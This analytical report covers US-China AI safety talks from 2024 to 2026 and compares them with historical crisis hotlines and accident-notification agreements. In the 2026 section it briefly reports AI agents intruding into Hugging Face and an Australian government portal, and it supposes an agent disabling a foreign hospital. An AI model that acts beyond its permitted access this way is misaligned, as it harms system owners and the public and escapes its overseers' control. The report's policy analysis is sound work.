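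In Lima, Xi told Biden that neither country should try to stay ahead by depriving the other of its right to development. He named China's right to development as one of four red lines. He was speaking about the whole relationship, so his remarks are only indirect evidence of how China views AI safety proposals. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a similar argument about AI. She favours exchanges on incident reporting and model testing, but writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines on its own.

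An incident channel lets countries report accidents without limiting anybody's AI, so suspicion of limits gives China little reason to refuse one. China also accepted a limit in Lima, though a very mild one, and suspicion could explain why that took a year.

Sullivan also suggests a simpler explanation, that Chinese officials were not very worried. They were less preoccupied than the Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese companies were concentrating on using AI in factories and services, so loss of control seemed abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and went to Geneva, doubts this. He says Chinese researchers follow American work closely, and that leaders of China's top AI laboratories have complained that a shortage of computing power holds them back. But this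 only shows what researchers and laboratory leaders thought, and ministry officials could still have found the subject remote.

An American negotiator can meet Chinese suspicion by proposing something that limits nobody, but would need to answer indifference with evidence that the danger is real. Both accounts of Chinese motives come from former American officials with a stake in how people judge the Geneva meeting, and the public Chinese record is too general to settle the question.

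### The dispute over export controls

Chinese officials brought up American technology restrictions in Geneva, in Beijing in August 2024 and in Lima, where Xi raised them himself. Discussing these restrictions could slow AI talks by leaving less time for other topics, and the officials responsible for AI safety usually have no power to change the chip rules.

China could also withhold cooperation on safety until Washington relaxed the controls. American officials would not make that trade, so the talks could not have advanced if Beijing had insisted on it. In Lima, Sullivan said Biden had "made no bones about" the policy, and that he would urge the next administration to keep it.

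But the evidence that Beijing made lifting export controls a condition for talks is weak. Chinese officials complained about the controls but did not publicly set that condition, and Xi agreed to the nuclear statement with the controls still in place. A week after the Geneva talks, Manoj Harjani wrote in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that he expected the controls to remain a sore point in future AI talks, and thought nobody could fully separate those talks from the rest of the relationship.

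Many American experts want to try keeping chip controls out of the AI talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, favours tighter controls but argues that they would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the talks should exclude chips. They also warn Washington against using the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, since Beijing would see that as another attempt to hold it back.

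The events of 2026 support McGuire on this point. A Fudan University analysis of the May summit quotes U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first told reporters that the subject had not come up, then that it had. Four weeks after the summit, Washington sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to its newest models and later lifted the restriction on only one. The two governments still agreed on an incident channel in September.

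### What each side would have to reveal

Officials cannot discuss AI risk in much depth without disclosing sensitive information. To explain how a government tests whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, they would have to describe what the test looks for. According to Asia Society, the National Nuclear Security Administration and American national laboratories began testing Anthropic's models for this danger in a Top Secret setting in April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks. The Americans who knew most about the subject could presumably have told Chinese officials very little about it.

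China has an incentive to withhold details about its models whether they are weak or strong. Details of weak models would confirm that American controls are working, and details of strong ones would give Washington a reason to tighten them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that some Americans wonder whether China's stated focus on applications is cover for a secret AGI programme.

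Even a technical request can look like an attempt to obtain secrets. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a system to assess its safety properly, but according to Asia Society, people in Washington can easily hear this as pressure to hand over American technology. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

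However, secrecy probably did little to delay the early talks. By both official accounts, the Geneva delegations described their general approaches, and neither government had to reveal anything to agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Secrecy matters more when officials decide what to include in an incident report, a stage they had not reached by early 2026.

### Approval from the top

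Every agreement in the record came out of a meeting between presidents. Freeman expects Chinese officials to wait for their top leaders in a crisis. If Chinese negotiators do the same, they have to send each new American idea back to Beijing. Asia Society adds that the Foreign Ministry cannot commit the military, the security services or the economic planners. It argues that the officials who matter most are those who can explain advanced AI to Xi and shape his view of its dangers, and they may never meet an American.

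But Xi had already approved talks at Woodside, according to Sullivan, and the Geneva meeting still produced almost nothing. Perhaps Xi approved only a conversation, and Yang Tao had no authority to go further. If so, the leadership's lack of urgency limited the talks more than slow paperwork did.

Another, more ordinary explanation for why agreements come at summits is that diplomats like to save results for their presidents to announce. MacCarthy and Schonander think that each government already intended to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that in 2024 negotiators were bargaining over when and how to say so. Like China, the United States needed its leader's approval, and it restarted talks only when Trump wanted them.

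### American elections and the value of an American promise

A new American president can end a dialogue by not continuing it. The officials who know the subject leave, and their replacements have other priorities. Harjani warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks, and Sullivan's account of the transition suggests Harjani was right.

Asia Society puts more weight on who ran the talks. It argues that the channel ended mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran it, without an agency that had both technical knowledge and authority over advanced models. A technical agency might have kept some expertise and contacts, since the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute survived the change of administration under a new name, CAISI. But CAISI could hardly have kept talking to Beijing if the White House had no interest, so putting a technical agency in charge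 would probably not have saved the dialogue.

Biden's team wanted a second round of talks in the eight months before Trump took office but did not get one. The election does not explain this delay, although Chinese officials may have been waiting to see who won. Sullivan said that neither Xi nor Wang discussed the election with him in August 2024, but that the Chinese side recognised that elections and transitions were sensitive periods.

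For Beijing, the larger problem is that a later president may drop whatever an earlier one agreed to. In Lima, Xi told Biden that if the United States "always says one thing but does another", it would undermine trust. He did not link this to changes of president, but an anonymous commenter on Geopolitechs, a site about Chinese technology policy, did, arguing that China should not lock itself into agreements that Americans cannot guarantee after a change of leadership. One comment is not evidence of what Chinese officials think, but Sullivan's answer about Trump shows that the argument has a factual basis.

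How much a broken U.S. promise would hurt China depends on what China gave up in return. If it had delayed a major AI programme for two years and the next president abandoned the deal, it could not get those years back. If a president abandoned an incident channel, China would have lost some staff time and whatever it had disclosed in earlier warnings, and it could stop sending warnings the same day. The credibility objection is therefore strong against a treaty that limits AI but fairly weak against a channel. However, a government used to receiving warnings might assume that silence on an abandoned channel meant nothing had gone wrong. The United States runs the same risk, since China has suspended military contacts during political disputes.

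### The case against talks in Washington

In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal AI governance talks with China. He attributed this to a belief that the AI race is winner-takes-all. If the first country to build AGI can use it to improve its own AI and pull further ahead, even a small delay could decide the outcome, and an agreement that slowed the leading country would be very bad for it.

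Opponents can also point to past deals with China. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington now believes that American companies lost out from China's entry into the World Trade Organization and from the Obama administration's cybersecurity agreements with Beijing. The newspaper describes Beijing as repeatedly winning concessions by saying it is behind. Some people at Anthropic, which has championed diplomacy, worry that China could use its weaker position to constrain American industry in the same way.

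R Street Institute bases its case against formal agreements on two treaties under which the countries that complied fell behind. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built the ships it wanted, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

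R Street expects AI to be worse in both respects. Inspectors could measure a battleship, but a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same from outside as one that breaks it. R Street therefore advises Washington to hold talks but not sign an agreement. It also worries that Treasury officials, who are used to negotiating signed deals, will turn a useful conversation into binding commitments.

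This is a good argument against unverifiable limits on AI, but it is much weaker against an incident channel. R Street approves of crisis channels and praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. If China promised to report accidents and then hid them, American companies could still build the models they had planned. The United States would lose something by reporting its own failures and learning nothing in return, but it could then shorten its reports or stop sending them.

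McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could manage, VOA reported. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore does not want to slow down, and China does not want rules that might preserve the American lead. McGuire still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. MacCarthy and Schonander, who would attempt less themselves, quote him as favouring eventual agreements that would put "modest constraints" on American AI as well as some on China's.

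McGuire could easily be right that competition limits governments to small agreements, but that does not explain why they held no talks at all in 2025. A second Geneva meeting would have been well within that limit.

Expert and congressional opposition had limits, as the timing of Mehta's description of Washington shows. The Los Angeles Times published it the week Trump agreed at the Beijing summit to start a dialogue. Opponents in Congress could block a treaty or refuse to fund a new office, but they could not stop the president from sending officials to a meeting.

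### Which causes fit the dates

A cause that was equally strong when talks lapsed and when they resumed cannot by itself explain either change. The table gives a rough judgement of how strong each cause was in the three periods.

| Possible cause | November 2023 to January 2025: some talks | 2025 to early 2026: no talks | May 2026: agreement to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing suspects a trap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
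| U.S. export controls | In force | In force | In force, with some sales allowed |
| Fear of revealing secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many in Washington oppose talks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xi approves of talks | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| The White House wants talks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese leaders feel urgency | A little | Unclear | More, according to Sullivan |

Distrust and export controls help explain why Geneva achieved so little and why the Lima statement was so short. But they persisted throughout the period, so they do not explain why talks stopped in 2025 or restarted in 2026. The timing best matches changes in the White House's interest, which was present under Biden, disappeared when Trump took office and returned in the spring of 2026, after Mythos had alarmed officials in both capitals.

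That evidence is weaker than it looks. Three periods are very few for testing seven causes, and calling an administration interested because it held talks is somewhat circular. Sullivan's statement that Trump's team showed no interest is separate evidence, but it comes from a political opponent defending his own policy.

Changes in the general state of relations could also account for some of the gap. In the autumn of 2025 China imposed what Sullivan calls "extreme" export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need. By May 2026 Trump was in Beijing on a state visit. Starting AI talks during the rare earths dispute would have been harder, whatever the White House thought of AI.

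The constant causes probably also made it easier for the talks to lapse. Because distrust had kept the Geneva talks so limited, Trump's team inherited one meeting, one sentence about nuclear weapons and no date for a second round. It did not have to cancel anything, and no agency in either capital depended on the talks enough to defend them. A dialogue with regular meetings and a working alert line would have been harder to drop unnoticed.

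The greatest uncertainty is when Chinese leaders became willing to talk. Sullivan says Beijing's urgency has risen since 2024, but no Chinese official has explained publicly what changed or when. If Chinese leaders were already willing in 2025, Washington's lack of interest was the main obstacle, but if they became willing only in the spring of 2026, an American invitation a year earlier might have led only to another meeting like Geneva.

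## When crises have produced channels, and when they have not

Alarm preceded the new AI talks of 2026. The usual example of a crisis producing a channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which began working within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. These two cases alone do not show that governments agree on emergency channels only when something frightens them.

The catalyst hypothesis is that an alarming event gets leaders' attention, shows both sides a loss they would share, and makes an existing proposal acceptable. If this is right, an agreement should follow within months and fix the weakness the event exposed. The same proposal should have failed in calmer years. Events that frighten only one side should achieve much less.

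The political scientist John Kingdon made a general version of this argument in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, based on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He described problems, policy ideas and politics as three streams that mostly run separately. When they come together, a "policy window" opens, and officials may adopt an idea that specialists have promoted for years. A disaster can open a window, but so can a change of government or a scheduled event such as a budget. Kingdon found that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself, and that windows soon close. A channel between two rivals is harder to set up than a domestic policy because it needs a window in both capitals at once.

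### Two scares that led to quick agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, relied heavily on ordinary diplomatic telegrams. At 4:43 p.m. on 26 October, a messenger brought the American embassy in Moscow a long letter from Khrushchev suggesting a way out of the crisis. The embassy's translation, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), is dated 7 p.m. A note in another copy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), records its arrival at the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead, so the letter took about eleven and a half hours to reach the White House, more than nine of them after the embassy had dated its telegram.

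During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Washington and Moscow took up to 12 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone in the White House* (2013). By 28 October 1962, the leaders were communicating through public radio broadcasts. Kennedy replied to a Soviet broadcast before the official text had reached him (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

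The idea of a direct link was already several years old. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces unsuccessful proposals back to at least 1958. A presidential task force recommended a link in 1961, but neither the American military nor the State Department approved it, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* (2023). By July 1962, at disarmament talks in Geneva, both governments had proposed better communications between their leaders. But the Soviet proposal was part of a plan for complete disarmament, and Moscow would not separate the two, according to the official American history printed with *Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963).

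On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington submitted a paper that allowed governments to adopt a direct communications link without the other measures in the package. Moscow accepted on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed on 20 June, and the link began working on 30 August. The crisis seems to have led American agencies to drop their objections and Moscow to accept one useful measure when it could not get the whole package. The American paper also said that governments did not need to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the link, which probably saved months of argument about definitions.

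Chernobyl led to an even faster agreement. A reactor at the Soviet power station exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation set off an alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden, and Swedish officials began asking where it came from. The Soviet government announced the accident at 9 p.m. that day, almost 68 hours after the explosion. On 5 May the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. Nine days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international early warning system. Experts drafted the text in Vienna that summer in less than four weeks, and governments began signing the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion.

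They could draw on voluntary guidelines on reporting cross-border releases, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published in January 1985. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 had not been enough to make governments go further. It released little radiation and did no harm abroad.

The convention requires notification when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed a border, or could cross one, in a way that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The government must then tell the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. This applies even if a private company runs the plant. Notification is optional for accidents involving nuclear weapons.

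The convention sets no radiation threshold and no deadline in hours, so the government that had the accident is the first to judge whether the convention applies. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia never acknowledged a release. The amounts over Europe were too small to hurt anyone, so Russia could have argued that the convention did not apply.

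### Two agreements that took years

Collisions at sea were an obvious problem for both the American and Soviet navies, but the two sides took five years to agree on a remedy. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That month, a Soviet destroyer collided with a British aircraft carrier, the *Ark Royal*, and two Soviet sailors died. The collision may have influenced the Soviet decision, or the timing may be a coincidence.

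Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that incidents involving destroyers in April 1970 and October 1971 made it obvious that something had to be done. But both came after the American invitation to talks, and the second occurred in the same month as the first session. That session took place 43 months after the invitation, and the agreement was signed seven months later. The naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each, which Smith attributes to practical discussions away from political attention.

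The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Richard Nixon's summit there. It took effect the same day, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972). It sets out how crews should avoid one another, bans simulated attacks, and provides for warnings of dangerous activities, exchanges of information about incidents and annual reviews. American and Russian delegations celebrated its fortieth anniversary together in 2012, according to the Naval Historical Foundation (2022), but nobody expected a celebration in 2022, with Russia at war in Ukraine.

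No single crisis produced the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In 1983 a working group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner called for centres that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The worst scares of the decade came several months later, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023). On 1 September the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. On 26 September its warning system wrongly reported five American missiles, and a colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November Soviet forces raised their readiness because it looked as if a NATO exercise might be preparation for a real attack.

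Fear was not enough to produce an agreement in 1984. A Senate resolution urged talks that year, but President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not agree to expert discussions until November 1985. The State Department's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) records informal expert meetings in May and August 1986, formal negotiations in January and May 1987, and a signing on 15 September 1987. The first expert meeting took place nine days after the Chernobyl accident, but the two leaders had agreed to such talks five months before it.

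According to the Los Angeles Times' *Treaty Is Ready--but Centers on Risk Reduction Are Not* (1987), the Pentagon thought Soviet spies could operate from the risk reduction centres, and Soviet officials worried that a centre in Moscow would expose state secrets. American agencies spent months arguing over which should host the Washington centre. Neither centre existed in December 1987, three months after the signing. Both opened on 1 April 1988.

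Warner told the newspaper that the plan advanced only once it was clear that both governments would drop their "hard rhetoric" and start negotiating. Blechman and Krepon (1986) had predicted this fairly well in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, where they noted Soviet scepticism about American motives and thought Moscow might accept the centres if relations improved in substance. The centres also became useful because the two governments needed somewhere to send the data required by the treaty on medium-range missiles. American agencies settled the hosting dispute in late November, once the centres' role in that treaty was clear.

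The senators had wanted the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage incidents of nuclear terrorism. The governments settled on a narrower design, in which the centres would exchange notices but have no role in managing crises. This left fewer opportunities for espionage and gave each government less to object to.

### An agreement made under threat

In June 2015 the U.S. government disclosed that hackers had copied records from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that keeps files on federal employees. The stolen data covered about 22 million people, including applicants for security clearances. The Director of National Intelligence called China the leading suspect, and Beijing denied responsibility.

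On 30 August the Washington Post reported that the White House was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals over the theft of trade secrets. Xi was due in Washington less than four weeks later. He first sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, for talks on the dispute, and on 25 September Xi and President Barack Obama announced a cyber agreement. It included the promise on commercial theft, cooperation on cybercrime investigations, a ministerial dialogue twice a year and a hotline for resolving problems with requests for help.

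The agreement did not fit the breach very well, because it did not restrict ordinary espionage, which the United States also wanted to continue. Personnel files are a normal target for intelligence agencies. The threat of sanctions just before a state visit probably explains the agreement's timing better than any shared alarm over the stolen files.

The dispute had already interrupted one channel, a working group on cyber issues that the two countries started in 2013. Beijing suspended it in May 2014 after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. The 2015 agreement restored contact for a while. The new dialogue met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016, and Miller dates the hotline to 2016. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and apparently never again. The two governments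 promised at that meeting to maintain the hotline, but little public evidence shows that officials relied on it in a serious incident.

A threat can push a government to sign an agreement quickly, but afterwards that government has less reason to keep the arrangement going. In this case the other government also changed presidents and priorities, so the threat alone does not explain the arrangement's decline.

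### How long the five agreements took

The table measures each delay from the event that people usually cite. The choice of event affects the length of the delay, especially in the maritime case, where counting from the *Ark Royal* collision would shorten it from five years to 18 months.

| Agreement | Event | Earlier proposal | Date of agreement | Delay | Start of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
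| U.S.-Soviet hotline | Cuban missile crisis, to 28 October 1962 | By 1958 | 20 June 1963 | 8 months | 30 August 1963 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | *Walker* collisions, May 1967 | American invitation, March 1968 | 25 May 1972 | 5 years | Same day |
| Early notification convention | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | IAEA guidelines, January 1985 | 26 September 1986 | 5 months | In force 27 October 1986 |
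| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | No single event; scares from September 1983 | Nunn-Warner report, 1983 | 15 September 1987 | 4 years | 1 April 1988 |
| U.S.-China cyber agreement | Personnel breach, disclosed 4 June 2015 | Working group, 2013 | 25 September 2015 | 16 weeks | Hotline in 2016 |

All five agreements had an earlier proposal or working body to build on, so having one cannot explain why some took months and others took years, though it may still be necessary. The Vienna experts probably could not have finished in four weeks if they had first had to come up with the idea of a reportable release.

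The political climate explains more of the difference. The naval agreement and the risk reduction centres both came when Washington and Moscow were agreeing to limit nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis helped to improve the climate. Summits mattered too, since the 1972 and 2015 agreements were both ready for a presidential meeting. This fits Kingdon's point that some policy windows open on a known date. It also means a crisis shortly before a summit may get credit for an agreement that diplomats were already preparing.

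### The missing cases

Histories of hotlines start from hotlines that were established, so they leave out most crises that did not lead to one. This selection bias makes crises look much more likely to produce hotlines than they are.

An example with invented figures shows the size of the error. Suppose two rivals have a serious crisis in 20 of 60 years, and agree on a channel in four of those crisis years and in one of the 40 quiet years. Crisis years then account for 80% of the channels, but only 20% of crisis years produced one. A channel was still eight times as likely in a crisis year as in a quiet year, when the rate was 2.5%. Someone who studied only the five channels could calculate the 80% but neither of the other rates, which a government would need before deciding to wait for a crisis.

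Berlin in 1961 is the best case to compare with Cuba, because neither Washington nor Moscow moved to set up a direct link. That October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing between the two halves of the city. Kennedy and Khrushchev were already in power, and Kennedy's own task force recommended a link that year. Perhaps Berlin frightened the two leaders less than Cuba did. Informal contacts between Kennedy's brother Robert and a Soviet intelligence officer had also worked fairly well, which made the lack of a link less obvious.

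In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan and killed nobody. India acknowledged the mistake two days later. The accident exposed a gap in the two countries' agreement on advance notice of missile tests, which covered only ballistic missiles. India rejected Pakistan's call for a joint investigation, and the two countries do not appear to have closed the gap.

A crisis can also delay a channel that is nearly ready. By mid-2012, China and Japan had largely agreed on the design of a link between their defence authorities. In September, the Japanese government bought three islands that China also claims, and Beijing broke off the talks. The link began working in June 2018, almost six years later. The 2001 aircraft collision and the 2023 balloon incident likewise made contact between Washington and Beijing harder.

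Governments have set up many channels through quiet diplomacy. Miller lists 18 hotlines that governments agreed to after the original one. The Soviet Union set up hotlines with France in 1966 and Britain in 1967 without a comparable scare, and Miller describes the 2015 hotline between the United States and India as a way to strengthen a partnership. The U.S.-Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 grew out of talks on limiting nuclear weapons.

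Other cases are hard to classify. The United States and China set up a presidential link and signed a maritime agreement in 1998, about two years after the Taiwan Strait crisis. These could be a delayed response to the crisis or a product of better relations. If rivals have a scare every few years and a long enough delay is allowed, almost every agreement will seem to follow a crisis. The hypothesis that crises produce channels is easier to test if the delay must be under a year, which includes the 1963, 1986 and 2015 cases but excludes those of 1972 and 1987.

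A channel that began without a crisis may still work well in one. On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert while the Pentagon's military link with Moscow was down. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. By then, American and Russian staff had been exchanging routine messages through the centres for more than 13 years.

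### Near misses, shared accidents and hostile acts

A near miss should in theory be the easiest event to learn from, because it frightens people without leaving either side many deaths to avenge. The Cuban missile crisis came closest to being a near miss, although an American pilot died and both governments had acted deliberately. By the time negotiators discussed the hotline, the leaders had settled the immediate dispute, and neither government had to accept blame to sign the agreement.

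But a near miss can persuade only those who know about it. Petrov's false alarm stayed secret for years, and American leaders did not know in 1983 how much Moscow feared a first strike, so they saw less need to hurry than the Soviets did. The scares may still have helped in the long run. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, a Soviet official who worried about nuclear war after the airliner's destruction and later became Gorbachev's chief foreign policy adviser.

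Even a known near miss may lead to an agreement but no working channel. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Norway had notified the Russian Foreign Ministry beforehand, but the notice never reached the radar operators. The United States and Russia agreed in 1998 to share warnings of missile launches, and in 2000 to build a joint centre in Moscow for this purpose, but the centre never opened.

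Accidents that harm several countries have produced channels more often. After Chernobyl, no government needed to decide whether Moscow had meant to contaminate Sweden. Every country with reactors could imagine having the next accident, and every neighbour of such a country wanted a warning. The Soviet government had also suffered for its silence, and proposing a warning system let it help fix the problem. At sea, a collision could kill sailors on both sides, and the navies could agree on rules without settling who had caused the earlier accidents.

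Hostile acts usually lead to blame rather than new channels, because a government that accepts a channel may seem to excuse the attack or admit to it. The 2015 agreement is the main exception among the five, and it needed a threat of sanctions. The destruction of the Korean airliner in 1983 also led the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union to agree in July 1985 on direct communications between air traffic controllers in the North Pacific. Controllers could help a lost aircraft whatever their governments thought of the shooting, but even this narrow agreement took almost two years.

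Which of these categories a crisis falls into depends partly on what governments believe happened. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Washington said the crew had mistaken it for a fighter, while Tehran called it a deliberate crime. The two governments disagreed about whether it was an accident, and they reached no agreement on preventing another shootdown.

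An AI agent that disabled a foreign hospital would raise the same problem. If both governments soon accepted that it was an accident, and if companies in both countries had lost control of similar agents, they would have some of the motives that led governments to create channels after Chernobyl. If the affected government believed it was an attack, the situation would be more like those of 2001 and 2023, and officials who proposed a channel would look weak at home.

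## What brought about the 2026 agreement on an AI channel

The 2026 agreement was less clearly a response to an incident than the Cuba and Chernobyl cases were. A new American model alarmed officials in April, and a senior American official proposed a channel in May, more than two months before anyone disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems over the summer. Trade negotiators then settled the outline just before a summit, and in September Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Ten weeks after the summit, there was still no public sign that the channel was working.

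| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces its Claude Mythos model |
| 10 May | A senior U.S. official says the two countries should have an AI channel |
| 14 May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| July to September | OpenAI's agents turn out to have entered Hugging Face and an Australian government portal |
| 20 September | Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI at trade talks in New York |
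| 24 September | Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on the channel |
| 10 November | Bessent describes the channel in a speech |
| 16 November | Washington issues new chip rules |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 27 November | Date one newspaper gave for the next AI dialogue |

### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its capabilities. According to the Los Angeles Times, people across the industry and the government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the newspaper that alarm in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions, before Trump's state visit to China, about reviving talks on an emergency channel.

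On Sunday 10 May a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it had with China in other sensitive fields, though its form and level of formality were undecided. The same administration had let the Geneva talks lapse, but Sullivan told the newspaper that Trump's team had changed its attitude "in the past few weeks".

The Beijing summit four days later produced an agreement to start a dialogue, but no announcement of an emergency channel.

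### A summer without a meeting

Officials planned to open formal AI negotiations after the Beijing summit. They disagreed about the talks' scope and timing, according to 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, a South Korean account of South China Morning Post reporting. Four months passed without a formal AI meeting. In that time, OpenAI acknowledged its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the Australian government learned about the intrusion into its Medicare portal.

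By mid-September the heads of American AI companies were calling for the two countries to coordinate on safety standards, and some also wanted to slow development. Both governments rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry warned against spreading panic, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, which was relaying a report by the American outlet Axios. The rejection ruled out the more ambitious agreements, but a channel was still possible.

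Bessent said in a statement to Axios that the United States still led in AI and that he was willing to discuss how to avoid shared risks and keep the two countries' systems from splitting apart. He expected to cover both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. A senior official said it made sense for the Treasury secretary to lead because he and Greer were already the main officials dealing with China.

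On 20 September the two men met He Lifeng in New York, according to Caixin, a Chinese business publication. The plan was to cover AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues in a few hours, so the separate AI negotiation had become one item on a trade agenda. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety events. He added that senior officials would discuss risks and communication again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to iFeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Trump and Xi therefore approved what their negotiators had already agreed in outline.

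### What the two governments announced in September

After Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own account of the results. An AFP report in The Straits Times quoted the Chinese account, and InfoCom, a Greek technology site, summarised the American one.

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | For "SI" incidents, to help de-escalate serious ones | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
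| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Respects the American wording but keeps "AI" |
| Start date for the channel | None given | None given |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |
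| Who staffs each end | Not stated | Not stated |
| What each side must share | Not stated | Not stated |

The two accounts agree on the substance, partly because there is little of it. In the American account, the channel's purpose is to calm serious incidents. That makes it more like a hotline than a duty to report accidents, since officials can de-escalate an incident only after both sides know about it.

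The two governments also left it unclear whether New York was the first session of the dialogue. Both used the word "next" for the November exchange, which implies that New York was the first. But Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, a Turkish report, says the U.S. administration described the November talks as inaugural.

The disagreement over names is minor, but it shows how differently the two governments report the same conversation. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump was more cautious, posting that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects American wording. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* interprets this as neither confirming nor denying Trump's account.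 In November Bessent again announced an agreement that Beijing did not confirm, this time on a much more serious subject.

### The weeks before Shenzhen

In October, officials on both sides were trying to agree on a basic framework for AI emergencies before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, and would work out the operating details later. 최 adds that they hoped to present AI cooperation as a major result of the summit and were considering a permanent body that would include researchers and companies as well as officials.

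Bessent sustained those hopes in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He presented the dialogue as a way to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, and said that in Shenzhen the two sides would discuss communication protocols for AI incidents, according to Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*. But several people familiar with the discussions told the same newspaper that the emergency mechanism was not yet operating, without explaining the delay. Until it was ready, they said, the two governments would largely rely on direct contacts between senior officials, which is roughly what they had before September.

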